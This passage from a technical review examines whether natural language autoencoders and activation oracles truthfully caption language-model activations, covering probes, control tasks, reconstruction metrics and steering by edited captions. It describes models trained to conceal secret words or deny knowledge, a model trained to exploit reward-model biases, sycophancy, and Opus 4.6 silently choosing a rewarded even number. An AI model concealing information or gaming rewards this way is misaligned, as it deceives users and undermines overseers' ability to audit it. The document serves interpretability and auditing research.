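The fantasy version avoids this difficulty because no model already associates an invented name with Veloria. Both captioning methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts reasonably well. When Li and colleagues prompted it directly, with phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it gave the right country 86 per cent of the time and was between 50 and 92 per cent accurate on the other attributes.

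A score of zero would be strong evidence against the captions if the activations had contained the facts, but it is uncertain whether they did. The target model produced the facts when a prompt asked for them, whereas the captioning test used a prompt that only stated a name. Processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not immediately require his favourite food. That fact might stay in the weights until a prompt requires it, or reach the activations only after the first 15 layers, which were the ones tested.

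Li and colleagues have some evidence on this from a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They trained probes on activations for 160 of the people and tested them on the other 40. The probes were right 18 to 38 per cent of the time. Guessing among ten equally common values would be right 10 per cent of the time, though some of the difference may come from some values being more common than others. These results don't suggest that the facts were easy to read from those activations.

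Karvonen and colleagues also report that activation oracles can recover biographical facts that researchers trained into a model and that do not appear in its input. The oracles were never trained on activations from such a model. The zero on the fantasy version therefore can't be due to a limit on captioning in general. It may come from the narrower training of Li and colleagues' captioning model, their choice of prompts and layers, or both.

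### Facts that only the captioning model had learned

Li and colleagues also reversed the test by training the captioning model on biographies from the larger fantasy dataset and using an ordinary Llama as the target. The target had not been trained on these biographies of invented people, so a captioning model that only translated its activations should have scored zero. The scores are below, beside those from an earlier test in which the target had been trained on the same biographies.

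| Attribute | Target had learned the facts: Patchscopes | Same: trained captioning model | Target had not: Patchscopes | Same: trained captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
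| Average | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Captions were about as accurate when the target model lacked the relevant facts as when it had them. The comparison is imperfect because the captioning model had not been trained on the people in the first test, whereas Li and colleagues describe the second as using names it had learned. Still, if the facts in the target had contributed much to the captions, removing them should have lowered accuracy.

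How much of this could be luck? A captioning model that has learned the list of possible values, but not who goes with which, will sometimes guess correctly. If an attribute has k equally common values and the model makes g different guesses, the chance that one of them is right is

$$P(\text{hit}) = \frac{g}{k}$$

The trained captioning model gives one answer, so guessing at random among ten values would make it right 10 per cent of the time. It scores 0.12 for country, which is barely above chance, and 0.45 for food, which is much higher. However, a model that always named the most common food could also beat 10 per cent, by a margin that depends on how unevenly the foods are distributed.

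Patchscopes again had 32 attempts at each question. If those attempts produced only four different values, they would include the right one by chance 40 per cent of the time, which is more than the 37 per cent Patchscopes averaged. Chance could therefore account for its whole result.

Li and colleagues noticed this problem in the shuffled dataset, where Patchscopes had done suspiciously well on sports and board games. They asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times without any activation, and again accepted any correct answer among the 32. It scored 0.19 on both attributes, compared with 0.24 and 0.27 for Patchscopes, so most of the apparent success was probably luck. They did not run this check on the reversed test, where the short lists of values make lucky guesses more likely.

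An ordinary Llama has never encountered the word "Veloria", so when a caption of its activations contains that word, the captioning model must have supplied it, even if it chose the word by chance. But the possibility of chance does undermine the more specific idea that the captioning model recognised the person from the activation and then recalled that person's attributes, since it may just have been picking from a list.

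The captioning model can also contribute reasoning of its own. Anthropic's summary of activation oracles gives the example of a target model that represents several clues about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might combine the clues itself and answer "Irish", even though the activation contained only the clues. A simple probe is less likely to do this because it can do little computation of its own.

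Changing the wording of a question can also reveal the captioning model's prior knowledge. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to their questions, such as that the answer "must be" some wrong value. Accuracy fell, especially for the trained captioning model. In the examples they looked at, this model was more likely to reject a false suggestion about a well-known subject, such as the United States, than about a less familiar one, such as Ukraine. This would be expected if the model compared the suggestion with its own knowledge.

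### Secret words

The best evidence that captions can contain information from neither the input nor the captioning model comes from models trained to keep a word secret. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of the open model Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to play a guessing game by giving hints about a particular word, such as "moon" or "gold", without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data or in the prompts they ran the models on. When they asked an activation oracle what the word was, it was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

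Neither the input nor the oracle itself easily explains this result. The secret word isn't in the input, and the oracle learned to read activations from the original Gemma, before anyone had given that model a secret. An oracle that always answered "moon" would be right for one model in 20, or 5 per cent, so a bias towards one word wouldn't explain the result either.

Two similar tests are less clear. In one, a model has been trained to treat every user as the same gender and to deny knowing it, so guessing would be right half the time. In the other, a model receives an instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text, and must follow it without revealing it. The oracle scored 59 per cent on this second test, against 52 per cent for the best earlier method of the same type. But the encoded instruction is in the prompt, so a captioning model that recovered the input might be able to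 decode it.

Prompting did better than the oracle on the base64 test. Researchers could often get the secret instruction by having the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is". When this works, the instruction isn't privileged in Li and colleagues' sense, because a person can obtain it without access to the activations.

### Captions of the difference between two models

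The tests on secret words become more convincing when researchers also remove the input from the vector they caption. The activation differences that Blasi Núñez and colleagues give their NLAs do this:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x; \theta_{\text{ft}}) - h_p(x; \theta_{\text{orig}})$$

Here x is the prompt, p is the token position, and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ and $\theta_{\text{orig}}$ are the weights of the fine-tuned and original models. Both models receive the same text, so whatever they represent in the same way cancels out. What remains should reflect the fine-tuning, although the two models may also process the same words differently.

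They tested 20 guessing-game models for each of four open models, using everyday prompts unrelated to the game. They used the released NLAs, which were trained only on the original models and so couldn't have learned the secret words. For most of the guessing-game models, at least one of four captions at some position contained the secret word.

The best positions were often before the user's prompt, in the standard system prompt and the formatting tokens around it. Activations there can't contain information about the user's prompt because the model hasn't reached it yet. These activations are also identical for every prompt, so 20 prompts amount to a single test at those positions, and the word tends to appear for nearly all of them or nearly none. Within the user's prompt, the success rate was mostly below 30 per cent for each model, but the successes were spread more evenly.

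Blasi Núñez and colleagues also counted how often captions for one model contained the secret words of the others. Most words appeared much more often in captions for the model whose secret they were. "Book" and, to a lesser degree, "song" were exceptions, because they appeared in the NLA's captions regardless of the model. Finding "book" in captions for the model whose secret is "book" therefore shows very little, though it would have looked like one of the best results without the comparison.

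Further training with a bonus for naming the secret word improved the captions for words left out of the training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of captions with the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent. Wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2 per cent, so the NLA hadn't just learned to list more nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share with the right word rose much less, from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent.

A separate experiment supports the idea that captions depend on the vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", which gives roughly "queen". The captions named the expected fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time at the best position and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. No text had produced these vectors, so the captioning model had no source text to recover. It could still draw on its own knowledge of how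 words are related, but that alone wouldn't explain why the captions so rarely mentioned the subtracted word.

These results are the clearest sign that captions can convey privileged information, but the case is favourable because each secret is one word, the researchers know what to look for, and they have the original model to subtract. The NLAs did less well on models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. An automated investigator using their captions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for describing the fine-tuning, compared with 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with an older method that needs no training. An investigator that could only question the models scored 1.80.

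### Auditing a model with a copy of itself

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs could help uncover a hidden behavior that was harder to find. They used a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Automated investigators had to find out what was wrong with the model. Those with an NLA found the root cause more often than those with the other tools tested, and they could succeed without access to the data that had caused the problem. The NLA was not trained on that data either.

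This is good evidence that NLAs help with audits, but weaker evidence about where the captions get their information. This NLA began as copies of the model under audit, so the captioning model's own weights already contained whatever that model had learned about reward models. Keeping the original data out of the NLA's training doesn't remove that knowledge.

Suppose a caption describes the model as expecting a certain style of answer to score well with a biased reward model. The activation may have represented this expectation, or it may have represented only the topic of the conversation, with the captioning model adding the rest from what it had learned about reward models. The caption would give the investigator a useful lead in either case.

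Whether a caption comes from the audited model's activations or from the captioning model's memory may not matter much for finding out what is wrong with the audited model. The captioning model's knowledge came from the audited model, so a caption that draws on it still reveals something true about what the audited model learned. The source matters a good deal for a claim about a particular conversation, because a caption written from memory can't show that the bias was active when the audited model chose its answer.

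Training a model to write captions may also make it disclose more information. Informal tests of an activation oracle for Qwen3-32B covered topics on which Qwen3-32B tends to omit information, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle sometimes disclosed more when it received no activations than when it received real ones. Its training had apparently weakened the tendency to omit this information, and an investigator could easily have concluded that its answers came from information hidden in the target's activations.

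One remedy would be to caption the audited model with an NLA made for the model as it was before the misaligned training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that this can work after light fine-tuning. Reconstruction scores stayed about the same or rose for the guessing-game versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two sizes of Gemma, but fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for Llama-3.3-70B on prompts about the game. A version of Qwen with extensive further training on code had changed too much for the original NLA to be usable, so the remedy may fail for models that have changed a lot.

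### The same words after different text

Researchers can also hold the words at the captioned position fixed and vary what came earlier. The same informal tests did this with mathematics problems in two forms, one complete and one missing a necessary quantity. The tests used 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the solution to either form and gave no hint of whether anything was missing. The oracle received only the activations from these phrases and had to classify the problem as complete or incomplete. It gave the same answer for both forms in 53 of the 54 cases.

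That suggests the oracle was responding to the words of the phrase rather than to anything carried forward from the problem. But no one had shown that the activations differed in the relevant way. The target might not have represented the missing quantity at that point, in which case the oracle could not have detected it.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why the target was about to backtrack partway through a calculation. About 10 per cent of its answers were correct and specific. A language model that read only the preceding text could explain about half of those cases, leaving roughly 5 per cent of all answers that that text didn't account for.

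The oracle did better when researchers changed the target's activations themselves, so that there was certainly something to find. They added a small amount of a "pirate" direction, too little to obviously change the target's writing. The oracle detected the change, while a model that read only the writing found nothing unusual. These experiments were small and informal, but they suggest that oracles can detect some states that the text doesn't reveal, though they often miss others or rely on nearby words instead.

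### Controls that separate the sources

No single control rules out both the input and the captioning model as the source of a caption. Supplying the text without the activation tests whether the input is enough to get the same caption. A separate control, which supplies the question without the activation, shows what the captioning model would have produced anyway.

| Control | What it tests | Example |
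|---|---|---|
| Give an ordinary model the input text and the question | Whether the text is enough for the answer | Li and colleagues on feature extraction |
| Rebuild the text from the activation and answer from that | Whether the activation contains enough of the text | Li and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| Ask the captioning model without an activation, or with one from an unrelated text | What it would say from its own knowledge or by guessing | Informal tests on withheld information |
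| Use a captioning model that never learned the fact | Whether its own knowledge is needed | Karvonen and colleagues on secret words |
| Subtract the original model's activation for the same text | Whether the answer depends on what fine-tuning changed | Blasi Núñez and colleagues |
| Count the same answer in captions of other models | Whether the captioning model favours certain words | Blasi Núñez and colleagues on "book" and "song" |

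The most useful addition to the reward-model audit would be to run the same captioning model on the unmodified model's activations from the same conversations. If the captions still mentioned biases in reward models, the captioning model would be supplying them from its own knowledge. If they didn't, that knowledge alone wouldn't explain the mentions in the audit, although the captioning model might still need it to put the activations into words.

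Negative results also need a control. When a captioning model fails to report a fact, a probe on activations from the same prompts and layers can show whether those activations contained the fact. A probe on different prompts or layers may find information that the captioning model never received.

An accurate caption can also fail the text-only control. A model that reads only the Dallas prompt can easily mention Texas, so a caption containing "Texas" would not beat the control. But the interventions on Claude show that it does represent Texas on the way to its answer, so the caption might accurately report that representation.

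Li and colleagues suggest looking for inputs to which the target and the captioning model would respond differently. If the captioning model changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, that is some evidence that it uses them. Researchers could create such a case by repeating the swap from Texas to California at an early layer and captioning a later one. The prompt would still mention Dallas, and the captioning model would still associate Dallas with Texas, so neither would explain a caption containing "California".

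## Information an activation contains and information the model uses

An activation can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. A caption can therefore describe the target model's state correctly without explaining its output. Researchers first ran into this problem with probes, which predict a chosen property from activations. Early studies found many grammatical properties this way. Belinkov recounts that some researchers took a probe's high score as a sign of how the model did its task.

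### What a probe can learn by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high score reflects the activations, since a probe trained on labelled examples might learn the task from the labels. They tested this with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The matching control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to memorise them.

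A linear probe on activations from ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2 per cent on the real task, and a small neural network scored 97.3. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2 per cent and the network 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control score to 80.6 per cent and hardly changed its score on the real task.

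Other researchers accepted the need for controls but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and isn't much like language.

### Information the model doesn't need

A model's activations may contain a property that the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model trained on that version.

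A probe recovered tense from these models about as well as from models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For one type of model, the scores were 82.8 and 82.9 per cent, where guessing would get 50. The automatic sorting by tense was imperfect and probably included a few other tenses, but they seem unlikely to explain such close scores. Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors that the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of model from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

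To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, then removed the directions the probe relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

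They trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed the directions it used too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from what was left. Removing any directions might make BERT's predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

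| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Word prediction, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

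BERT's final activations clearly contain information about where phrases begin and end, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. A caption saying that a phrase ends at a given word could well be true, but it would not help explain which word BERT predicts. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much damage removing that property did. Six properties are too few to rule out a general relationship, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the information.

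The result also depends on the task. In the table, BERT had the word itself in its input and mostly had to reproduce it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent. Removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 per cent. This suggests that BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when the task is harder. Removing part-of-speech information had much larger effects. In some sentences, BERT then replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

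A finding of no effect also does not prove that the model ignores a property, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed a property at an earlier layer, later layers sometimes recovered it. Removing a property can also remove correlated information, which can make the model appear to use a property that it doesn't.

Belinkov says the difficulty arises because researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's score does not depend on what the model does with the activation. Sometimes an intervention shows that the model does use the property. Belinkov cites Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), who used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and found that the model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

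### Why FVE can miss what matters

An NLA's reconstruction score has the same weakness as a probe's score. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, a and b, each with mean zero. The variance of a is 9, the variance of b is 1, and the model's output is b.

One caption gives the exact value of a and nothing about b. The best reconstruction is then (a, 0), which has an average squared error of 1, the variance of b. The total variance is 10, so

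$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{1}{10} = 0.9$$

This score is high, but the caption is useless for predicting the output because a contains no information about b. Another caption gives only the value of b. Its reconstruction is (0, b), with an average error of 9 and an FVE of 0.1, but a reader can predict the output perfectly from the caption.

More generally, suppose an activation has independent parts $h_i$ with variances $\sigma_i^2$, and the output is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i h_i$. A caption that conveys only the parts in some set S then has

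$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{share of output variance explained} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2 \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2}$$

The weights $w_i$, which determine how much each part affects the output, don't appear in FVE at all.

| Output | Caption conveys | FVE | Share of output variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | 0.9 | 0 |
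| b | b | 0.1 | 1 |
| a + 3b | a | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| a + 3b | b | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| a + b | a | 0.9 | 0.9 |

FVE is a good guide to the output in the last row only because both parts have the same weight there.

Squared distance counts errors equally in every direction, regardless of how later layers use that direction. FVE therefore gives more weight to information that accounts for more of the variance, even if that information has little effect on what the model does. This problem remains for real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, pass through nonlinear layers, and are rescaled to length 1 in NLA training.

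The BERT experiment gives some idea of how much directions in a real model can differ in their effect on accuracy. Removing 264 directions associated with parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random ones lowered it by about 4. The experiment doesn't test the example directly, because Elazar and colleagues didn't match the two sets for variance.

### Scoring a reconstruction by its effect on the output

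Researchers could instead run the target model on the reconstructed activation and measure how much its predictions change. Let h be the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction, and p(· | h) the probabilities the target assigns to the next token when it continues from h. The average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{h}) \big) \right]$$

This measure is 0 if the reconstruction changes no predictions. Elazar and colleagues used the same kind of measure to compare BERT's predictions before and after a removal. It was 3.21 after removing part-of-speech information, 0.36 after removing the matching random directions, and 0.01 after removing phrase-boundary information.

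To get a scale like that of FVE, one can compare this change with the change from substituting the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{h}) \big) \right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( p(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \bar{h}) \big) \right]}$$

In the example where the output is b, the caption that conveys a now scores 0 and the caption that conveys b scores 1. The GPT-4 experiment that replaced activations with an SAE's reconstructions used a similar test.

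Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited captions to change the planned rhyme they described, then replaced the original activation with the reconstruction from the edited caption. This didn't change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer at which earlier work had located the planning. The results may differ because the plan in Opus 4.6 has more effect at another layer or is spread over several tokens. If so, even a perfect caption of the chosen activation would have explained little about the rhyme.

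A good score doesn't prove that the reconstruction kept the information, because the target model may predict the same words using the same information from other positions. A bad score is also ambiguous, since a reconstructed vector may disrupt later layers simply by being unlike any real activation. A useful control would be to add to the original activation a random error as large as the reconstruction error, much like removing random directions from BERT. Comparing whole continuations would also help, because the target model may not use some of the information until several tokens later.

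If captions were scored by effect, a high score would show that the caption contains the information that matters to the output, in a form the reconstructor can use. It wouldn't show that the caption's wording is true, because the caption influences the score only through the reconstructed vector. The one-to-one code that leaves FVE unchanged would therefore leave this score unchanged too.

### Fixed questions and open-ended captions

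A probe tests for a property chosen in advance, so researchers can only study properties for which they have labelled data. Belinkov warns that this can bias their conclusions towards what they already thought was relevant. A captioning model does not have this restriction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find this particularly valuable in audits, which often begin with only a vague idea of why a model behaved as it did.

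A captioning model also has much more capacity than a linear probe to add conclusions of its own, as in the example of the Irish user. A linear probe that sorts activations of 4,096 numbers into 45 parts of speech has about 184,000 weights, and its output is always one of the 45 tags. A captioning model has billions of weights and can produce any sentence.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that control tasks can measure how much a captioning model contributes by itself. It used a prompted language model as a probe, which is closer to a captioning model than Hewitt and Liang's classifiers were. The prompted model scored 74.5 per cent on a control task with random parts of speech, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing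 via Prompting* therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random labelling. Each random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually contain a lot of information about which word they came from.

Unlike a linear probe, a captioning model may be able to read information that the target model stores in a nonlinear form. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that because a captioning model receives only one activation, it has less opportunity to draw extra conclusions than a model that reads the whole conversation. But they suspect that some information can't be put into words. For example, a model might be unable to describe the trigger for a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it), even though other techniques can detect the trigger.

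### Whether captions reveal that an influence changed the answer

Sood compares a probe and a caption on the same activation in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, an independent study published as a blog post. Sood asked two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, opinion questions and captioned their activations with the released NLAs. Each model answered every question twice, once in its original form and once with an influence added, such as a claim that most people in a survey had chosen option C. Sood counted a model as swayed if it changed its answer to the one the influence favoured.

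The captions came from the last token of the influenced prompt. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in the captions and tested it on questions that were not in its training data. The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On questions from an international opinion survey, the captions predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, with scores of at least 0.98. They also predicted which option the influence favoured, scoring 0.81 and 0.92 in the two runs where Sood could measure it. They were much worse at predicting whether the influence had changed the answer:

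| Basis for predicting whether the model was swayed | Persona who states a preference | Claim about what most people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| Linear probe on the whole activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |
| Linear probe on one dimension | 0.490 | 0.765 |

A caption can correctly mention both a preference for C and an answer of C even if the model would have chosen C anyway, so a reader may wrongly infer that the preference caused the answer. In these two tests, the captions were no better than the answer alone at distinguishing such cases from those where the preference changed the answer. For the claim about what most people chose, a single number from the activation predicted the outcome better than the whole caption did.

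The probe's success doesn't mean that the model represents the fact that it was swayed. The model was swayed if it would have answered differently without the influence, and Sood had to run it a second time to find that out. The activation may not contain this comparison. The probe could be detecting something correlated with being swayed, such as a weak preference on the question. It also had the advantage of being trained specifically to detect whether the model was swayed, whereas the NLA had to describe the activation in general.

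On a separate sycophancy dataset, in which a user states an opinion before asking a question, the captions scored far higher, at 0.83 to 0.92. Sood thinks this dataset is easier because it has only 32 distinct claims and the models were swayed in 47 per cent of trials, compared with 6 to 23 per cent on the survey questions. That may be right, but it means the title is too strong as a general statement. Captions also predicted the outcome better than the text of the question did in five of six runs, so they contain some relevant information.

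Sood suspects that reconstruction training never rewarded captions for including the missing fact. To test this, Sood added a sentence to each of 200 captions from the sycophancy data, stating either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it had not. Reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and it was worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. This fits the variance example, in which a fact can matter a lot to the output but contribute little to FVE. However, the reconstructor had probably seen few sentences like these in training, and most single claims hardly affect reconstruction.

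Sood also tried using a language model as a judge, and tested it by planting a special word in every caption from a swayed run. The judge was given pairs of captions and picked the swayed one 43 per cent of the time for Qwen and 70.5 per cent for Gemma. Sood stopped relying on the judge, concluding that it had missed the word. The test may be unfair, since a judge that detected the word in one pair might still be unable to tell which outcome the word marked.

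### Selecting the features that matter before describing them

Another approach is to find the part of the activation that affects the output and describe only that part. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto do this for image classifiers in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, using a method called TEXTER. They wanted to fix a problem with an earlier method, which described the features of the whole image. When a classifier labelled a photograph "cat", the earlier method produced the explanation "cushions". The photograph did contain cushions, but they weren't why the classifier chose "cat".

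TEXTER first estimates how much each unit in the classifier contributed to the chosen class c. The estimate, known as integrated gradients, is

$$s_j = (z_j - z'_j) \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F_c\!\left(z' + \tfrac{m}{M}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_j}$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of unit j, z′ is a baseline in which every unit is zero, and $F_c$ is the classifier's score for class c. The sum measures how sensitive the score is to unit j at M points on the way from the baseline to the real values. In the two-number example, where the output is b, the contribution of a is 0 and the contribution of b equals its value. A caption based on these contributions would leave out a, despite its large variance.

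TEXTER then takes the six units with the largest contributions and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to find the descriptions that best match this image. For the cat, the result was "whisker spots".

Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the artificial images preserved the classifier's decisions. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, made its original prediction on 92 per cent of the images. One classifier with the same transformer design as language models did so on only 11 per cent when the researchers used its ordinary units, but on 99 per cent when they used SAE features. This suggests that a similar method for language models would also need to separate an activation into features before selecting any.

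These figures support the choice of units more than the choice of words. TEXTER picks its descriptions from about 130 candidates that other models write after being told the predicted class, so an explanation of a "cat" prediction will probably sound right for a cat whatever information the classifier used. TEXTER's descriptions matched the artificial images better than the earlier method's did, but TEXTER had selected them for that match. Another test inserts and deletes the image regions that a description refers to, which comes closer to checking the words against the classifier's behaviour.

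TEXTER is perhaps most useful when the classifier is wrong. Yamauchi and colleagues describe a photograph of a water snake that a classifier labelled as a stick insect. TEXTER's explanation included "slender antennae", which the snake didn't have. The researchers think the classifier mistook background twigs for an insect's limbs. The phrase may be a good description of what led to the prediction, even though it is false as a caption of the photograph.

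## Testing captions against the model's behaviour and training data

Testing a role claim requires an intervention. In the Dallas study, this took a replacement model and groups of features that researchers had labelled by hand. An NLA makes the test simpler because its reconstructor can turn any text into an activation. A researcher can change a few words of a caption, put the reconstructed activation into the target model, and see what changes.

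Researchers have also checked captions without using the reconstructor, for example by searching the training data. A successful check, with or without the reconstructor, may confirm only part of a caption. It might show that the state exists, that the state affects the output, or that the state plays the role the caption describes.

### How the edit test works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit captions and steer with the result as follows:

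1. Take the target's activation h at one token and have the captioning model write a caption z.
2. Change the words of interest and leave the rest alone, which gives an edited caption z′.
3. Run the reconstructor R on both captions.
4. Subtract one reconstruction from the other to get Δ = R(z′) − R(z).
5. Rescale this difference, add it to the target's activation at the same token and layer, and let the target continue writing.

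The last step is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

The subtraction is meant to reduce the effect of the reconstructor's errors. The two captions are nearly identical, so their reconstructions should share most of their errors, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. Everything in the original activation that the caption omits also remains unchanged.

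The rescaling has a large effect. In the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found that changing one token of a caption turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, when it was already 22 degrees away from the true activation. Two vectors of length 1 that are 1.6 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 2 sin(0.8°), or about 0.028. Steering at α = 0.5 would stretch that difference by a factor of about 18.

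An edit that hardly changes the reconstruction score can therefore strongly affect the target. The same measurements help explain why. A false claim moved the reconstruction in a definite direction, but the movement was small and almost at right angles to the existing error, so it raised the error by just 0.06 degrees. But amplifying the difference also amplifies anything accidental in it, so the test needs controls.

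### Changing a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it already represented candidate words such as "rabbit" for the end of the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6. Their captions for the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggested that Opus had also planned a rhyme.

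The researchers rewrote one of these captions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, and steered Opus only at the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. They put the success rate at about half, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

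This is good evidence that changing the activation at the line break can change the ending, but weaker evidence that the activation holds a plan. The edited caption contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made "mouse" more likely everywhere, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. "Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Counting how often "mouse" appears earlier in the line could help tell these explanations apart, because it should be more common there if the vector promotes the word generally, but not if the vector encodes a plan for the ending.

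The result also provides no evidence about the unchanged parts of the caption. This caption quoted a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt, and both versions given to the reconstructor included that quotation.

The researchers also tried a stricter version, in which they discarded the original activation and put the edited reconstruction in its place:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \|h\|\,\frac{R(z')}{\|R(z')\|}$$

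This replacement removes whatever the caption left out and introduces the reconstructor's full error. It also doesn't amplify the new content, because the new vector is as long as the original. This version failed on Opus 4.6 but consistently worked on Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

The Haiku result is the stronger evidence for a planned rhyme because the original activation was gone from that layer and token, and the activation reconstructed from the edited caption was enough to determine the ending. The Opus results together suggest that the rhyme information at that layer and token affects the output when researchers amplify it, but does not control it at normal strength.

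The Opus caption could still be true, since the plan may have more effect at another layer. There is separate evidence that the choice of layer matters. When Bazzani and Mossing injected a concept into a model at layer 12, their standard NLA mentioned the concept more reliably when given an activation from layer 12 or 18 than one from layer 24, even though they had trained it on layer 24.

### Changing a reward into a penalty

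A better test of meaning would use an edit that doesn't mention the expected output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one in a toy setting that Nitishinskaya and Schoen had introduced. The system prompt contains a line of code that gives a reward for even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gives an odd number without the code, but when the code is present it almost always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward.

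The captions did describe even numbers as rewarded, raise the possibility that this was an alignment test, and show the model weighing odd and even answers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in captions of a single token, the closing bracket of the tag around the code, where references to the reward were especially strong. They averaged the difference over five captions, added it at that token only, and repeated the procedure ten times with new captions.

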